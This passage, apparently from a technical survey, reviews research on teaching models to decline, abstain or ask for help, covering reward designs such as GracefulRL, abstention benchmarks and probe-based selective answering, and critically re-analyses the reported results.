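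The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the harm each time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell shrink the permitted distance as T grows, so that the regret goes to zero, but slowly enough that the rate of asking does too. This kind of result needs the transfer assumption, because without some such link between inputs a single mistake anywhere can be fatal.

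*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to settings where some actions can't be undone. It compares the rewards of a learner and a mentor who start from the same point and then act separately, so an early mistake that harms the learner's prospects continues to count against it. With the same algorithm and similar assumptions, the average gap in reward per round goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the learner asks for help.

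The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. Their limit on this rate shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The table ignores the limit's other factors.

| Dimensions | Limit after a million rounds | Rounds until the limit is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

These are worst-case limits, and a real learner could need fewer questions. But the guarantee itself says little about inputs as complex as photographs.

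Novelty detection has to supply the measure of distance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and list it among the reasons their algorithm isn't ready for use. Learned confidence can't supply this measure, because the hint loss doesn't train it to track distance. Scores based on feature distance are closer to what the algorithm needs, but if a novel input has the same features as a familiar one, the measured distance is zero and the learner doesn't ask for help.

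The distance also has to match the risk. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, so advice about one applies to the other. If the danger rose sharply just above 3 mm, the two spots would still be close under a measure based on size alone, and the transfer assumption would fail for any reasonable L.

The guarantee assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, so it doesn't cover mentors who tire, like the radiologists in the drift experiments. The high number of questions may be easier to reduce. The algorithm starts with no data and learns only by asking, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect that if it started with a set of examples, its questions would no longer need to cover the whole space of inputs.

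## Language models trained to decline or ask for help

A language model can decline by writing "I don't know", so it needs no extra output for this. Developers can teach it to decline through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Usually a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. This favors guessing over declining, because a guess is sometimes right, so developers have to add a reward for declining.

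### A reward for declining

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r in between for declining. If an answer would be right with probability p, answering earns p on average and declining earns r. The best policy is therefore:

answer when p > r, and decline otherwise

This is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 1 − r. If declined questions go to an expert, r should be the expert's chance of being right minus the fee.

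Some researchers score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0. Answering then scores 2p − 1 on average, so the cut-off for p becomes (1 + r) / 2. With r = 0, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, whereas it should always answer if wrong answers score 0.

### Why training can end in constant declining

Chow's rule treats p as fixed, but training is meant to raise it. Suppose that early in training the model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, and r is 0.4. Declining has a higher expected reward than attempting the problem, so training makes the model decline more often. The model then produces fewer right answers to learn from, and may never reach the 40% success rate above which attempting has the higher expected reward.

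Policy gradient, the standard training method, also makes this state hard to leave. For example, a toy model might have three possible responses (a right answer, a wrong answer and declining), with one logit for each. If it declines 98% of the time and gives right and wrong answers 1% of the time each, its average reward at r = 0.4 is 0.402. The gradient that pushes up the logit for the right answer is 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero whenever one outcome becomes nearly certain.

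Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − r) · log(probability of a right answer) + r · log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

The logarithm is steep near zero, so a rare right answer has a large effect. In the toy model, the gradient on that answer's logit is now 0.59, about 100 times as large as before.

The training program estimates these probabilities from a group of responses to the same problem. Suppose that one response out of eight is right, five decline and two are wrong. GracefulRL divides a weight of 1 − r among the right answers and a weight of r among all the responses that aren't wrong. Both methods then subtract the group's average, which gives these values at r = 0.4:

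| Response | Policy gradient | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Declined | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.13 |

Policy gradient makes declining more likely here, while GracefulRL makes it less likely. If none of the eight responses is right, only the second weight remains, and GracefulRL also makes declining more likely.

The new formula also changes the best policy, as a short calculation that isn't in the paper shows. Suppose the model's attempts at a problem are right with a fixed probability s, and it attempts the problem a share t of the time. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

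best t = (1 − r) / (1 − s), or 1 if that is smaller

As under Chow's rule, the model should always answer when s is above r. When s is below r, it should still answer sometimes. At r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, for example, t is 0.4, while under Chow's rule the model would always decline. These extra attempts produce some errors, but they also produce right answers to learn from.

GracefulRL can still collapse. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze or, as a fallback, walk to an easily reached safe square. With policy gradient, the network stopped using the fallback at r = 0.1 and always used it at 0.3 or above. GracefulRL generally avoided both outcomes, but at r = 0.8 it also led the network to always use the fallback when each update used only 16 or 32 attempts instead of 64. The proof that GracefulRL's gradient doesn't vanish applies to the exact gradient, but training estimates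 the gradient from a sample of attempts, and a small sample may contain no successes.

### Results on mathematics and Minesweeper

For their main test, Arora and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, using five values of r between 0 and 0.8. They added a sentence after each problem to signal the value, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", so that one model can work at five levels of caution. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, switching from r = 0 to r = 0.8 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of problems solved by only 3.1 percentage points.

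That is a large gain for anyone who has to check the answers, but the model still answered too often to maximize its reward. An error rate of 79.1% leaves at most 20.9% right answers at r = 0, and so at most 17.8% at r = 0.8. No more than two thirds of the answers it gave at r = 0.8 were right (17.8 out of 26.7), although the rule is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 80%. The average reward was at most 0.76, and a model that always declined would have earned 0.80. The extra attempts that the formula encourages may explain this, or AIME may be harder than the training problems.

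The baseline in this test trained the model to output its confidence, and declined to answer when that confidence fell below a cutoff. GracefulRL solved more problems at the same error rate. But the baseline was a weak version of the threshold method, because its training had lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, and a smaller model output only three different confidence values.

A reward for the fallback can also help with tasks that take many steps. In Minesweeper, a player who reveals a mine loses at once, and Arora and colleagues count surviving without finishing as the fallback. With r = 0.5, the model finished 77.4% of its games and made a fatal error in 6.0%. Without a reward for the fallback, it finished 67.4% and made a fatal error in 17.0%. These errors became more frequent towards the end, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward.

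### Does declining carry over to unfamiliar questions?

As with the refusal losses for classifiers, the training reward doesn't constrain what the model does with questions unlike its training questions. Arora and colleagues therefore tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out necessary information or contain a false premise, and others have no known answer. The subjects include medicine, history and moral dilemmas.

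F1 here combines the share of declined questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. Average F1 rose from 0.472 at r = 0.2 to 0.677 at r = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Of the 8,220 questions, 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have an F1 of 0.62 on the whole set, though the comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over datasets. Much of the rise could come from declining more often rather than from choosing better which questions to decline. The two models were also scored differently, one by exact match for "I don't know" and the other by a language model acting as judge. Arora and colleagues don't report their model's score before training, which would show what the training added.

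Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, compared models before and after training and concluded that learning to decline is hard to transfer to other kinds of question. They trained the models on questions that depend on dates, each with a text to consult. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She was already divorced by then, so the right response is "No Answer". They then tested the models on other kinds of question, including 3,000 from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the unanswerable questions closely resemble the answerable ones. The table gives the SQuAD results of training on the easier date questions, with F1 calculated from the published counts.

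| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, before training | 83% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| 7 billion weights, before training | 13% | 1.3% | 0.22 |
| Same, after supervised training | 69% | 22% | 0.73 |
| A model that always declines | 100% | 100% | 0.68 |

After reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost never declined to answer SQuAD questions, although it still declined 38% of the unanswerable date questions. The larger model, which learned by copying reference answers, is an exception to the paper's conclusion. It became much better at declining on SQuAD but improved only slightly on two multiple-choice tests.

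AbstentionBench also includes SQuAD 2.0, so the choice of test questions can't fully explain why the two papers disagree. The rewards may matter more. Arora and colleagues gave a reward of r for declining any problem, so their model could learn to stop when its own reasoning was failing. Zhou and colleagues rewarded declining only when the question had no answer, giving 1 for that and up to 2 for a right answer. If a question has no answer with probability u, and the model would get half of the answerable questions right, the expected reward is u for declining and at most 1 − u for answering. The model should then decline only when u is above 0.5, but only 12.4% of the easier training questions had no answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the model learned to decline everything.

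The instructions differed too. Arora and colleagues kept the sentence about caution in their test prompts, so some of the apparent transfer may be the model following that instruction. Their model was also more than twice the size of the model Zhou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. To separate these causes, someone would have to test one model before and after each kind of training, using the same prompts, and report separately how often it declines answerable and unanswerable questions.

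### Asking for the missing information

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline questions that leave out necessary information and to state what is missing, since "I don't know" alone doesn't help the user. One example is a question that asks for x² + y but never defines y. The model receives a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if a second model judges that its explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for declining.

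These rewards encourage the model to guess if a problem is well posed but too hard, because a wrong answer is penalised less than declining. The training therefore encourages the model to decline only faulty questions, whereas GracefulRL also rewards a model for recognising that it can't solve a problem.

The table gives percentages on the paper's own test.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
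|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Before training, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 52.2 | 46.5 | 78.6 | 8.5 |

Abstain-R1 declined more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did, but putting five examples in the untrained model's prompt gave most of the improvement that training did. Learning to decline also reduced the gain in accuracy on answerable questions. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, which the paper emphasises, but the same training without unanswerable questions raised it to 67.5%.

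The model learned to say what was missing mostly in an earlier stage of training, when it copied explanations written by a larger model. With the full training, it declined and said what was missing on 55.1% of unanswerable questions. This fell to 8.5% without the earlier stage, but only to 50.2% without the reward for good explanations.

This test draws on the same datasets as the earlier training stage, so its questions resembled ones the model had trained on. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark the model hadn't trained on, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while wrongly declined questions rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is modest but fairly clean evidence that some of the skill carries over, because it compares the same model before and after training and counts both correct and incorrect refusals.

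### Robots that act when they should decline

When a model controls a robot, a wrong response can be a physical action. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, each paired with a photograph. Examples include handing over a rubber duck that isn't there, putting a keyboard inside a cup, and moving "the wooden block" when there are several. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot actions, did so on 16.5%.

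With the best prompting method, the rate at which the robotics model declined rose to 93.6%, so the model can decline when told to watch for such cases. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model can tell which instructions to decline, because every instruction in it calls for declining and a robot that refused everything would score 100%. To test that, a builder would also need to measure how many sensible instructions the robot refuses with the same prompt.

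The benchmark's labels may also contain errors, because a vision-language model lists the objects in each photograph and fixed rules then turn the list into impossible or unclear instructions. If the list omits a duck that is in the photograph, a request for the duck can be wrongly labeled impossible.

### Leaving declining out of the training

The rival approach is to train the model only to answer well, and to decide afterwards which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, do this in three steps:

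1. Train the model by reinforcement learning with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.
2. Label its answers to the training questions as right or wrong, and fit a probe to predict the label. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's internal features at the end of its response.
3. Withhold every answer for which the probe's estimate falls below a cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with three methods that train models to decline. R-Tuning teaches a model to add to its answer that it is sure or unsure. TruthRL uses rewards of +1, r and −1. UCPO adjusts the weight on declining during training. The test used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, with separate training for each pair of model and question set. For each comparison, they set the probe's cut-off so that it answered the same share of questions as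 the other method. The table gives the average selective risk in percent.

| Rival | Trained to decline | Probe on the original model | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A probe on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but beating TruthRL also required training the model for accuracy. Even then, the lead over TruthRL averaged only 1.5 points across three values of r, with wins in 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering and beat TruthRL by about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

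Zhang and colleagues split the selective risk into parts to find out why TruthRL beat simple thresholds. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and training teaches it to decline 30, including 24 it would have got wrong. Training also fixes 4 more of the remaining answers than it makes wrong. That leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 mistakes in 70 answers, a selective risk of 17%. The 24 out of 30 measures how well the model chooses what to decline, and the net gain of 4 measures how much its answers improve.

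Of the questions that TruthRL declined, 84.3% were ones the original model got wrong. Declining questions by a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, a score based on how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, gave 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers rather than better choices about which questions to decline. Similarly, image classifiers trained to refuse often did better when a builder ignored the refusal output and ranked their answers by softmax score.

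TruthRL also gave the builder little control over coverage. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining should make the model answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. But on one set of trivia questions, the three versions of Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the questions. With a probe, the builder can choose any coverage by moving the cut-off, without retraining.

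GracefulRL weakens this last objection, since one GracefulRL model covers a wide range of caution. But Zhang and colleagues didn't include it, and Arora and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained for accuracy plus a probe. Until someone runs that comparison at equal coverage, GracefulRL's gains don't show that a model has to learn to decline. The probe also remains untested on unfamiliar questions, because Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested it on questions from the same dataset.

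A cut-off on finished answers also comes too late when each step has consequences, as in Minesweeper. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a probe that can stop the model earlier. The probe is a small network that reads the model's internal features and estimates, after each token (the unit of text the model writes), the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops as soon as this chance falls below r, and it needs no retraining. Phi-3 had an accuracy of 16% on difficult mathematics problems, but with the probe, when it answered only a tenth of them, 64% of its answers were right. The other stopping methods they tested reached 34%.

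Stopping early saves computation, but it also prevents the model from recovering later in the response. The reward does not penalize length, so with perfect estimates, waiting until just before the end of the response would never reduce the model's reward. For a robot or a game player, the probe would have to run before each irreversible action, and the builder would still have to supply a safe fallback. GracefulRL trains the fallback together with the task, which is the clearest reason to prefer it for such agents.
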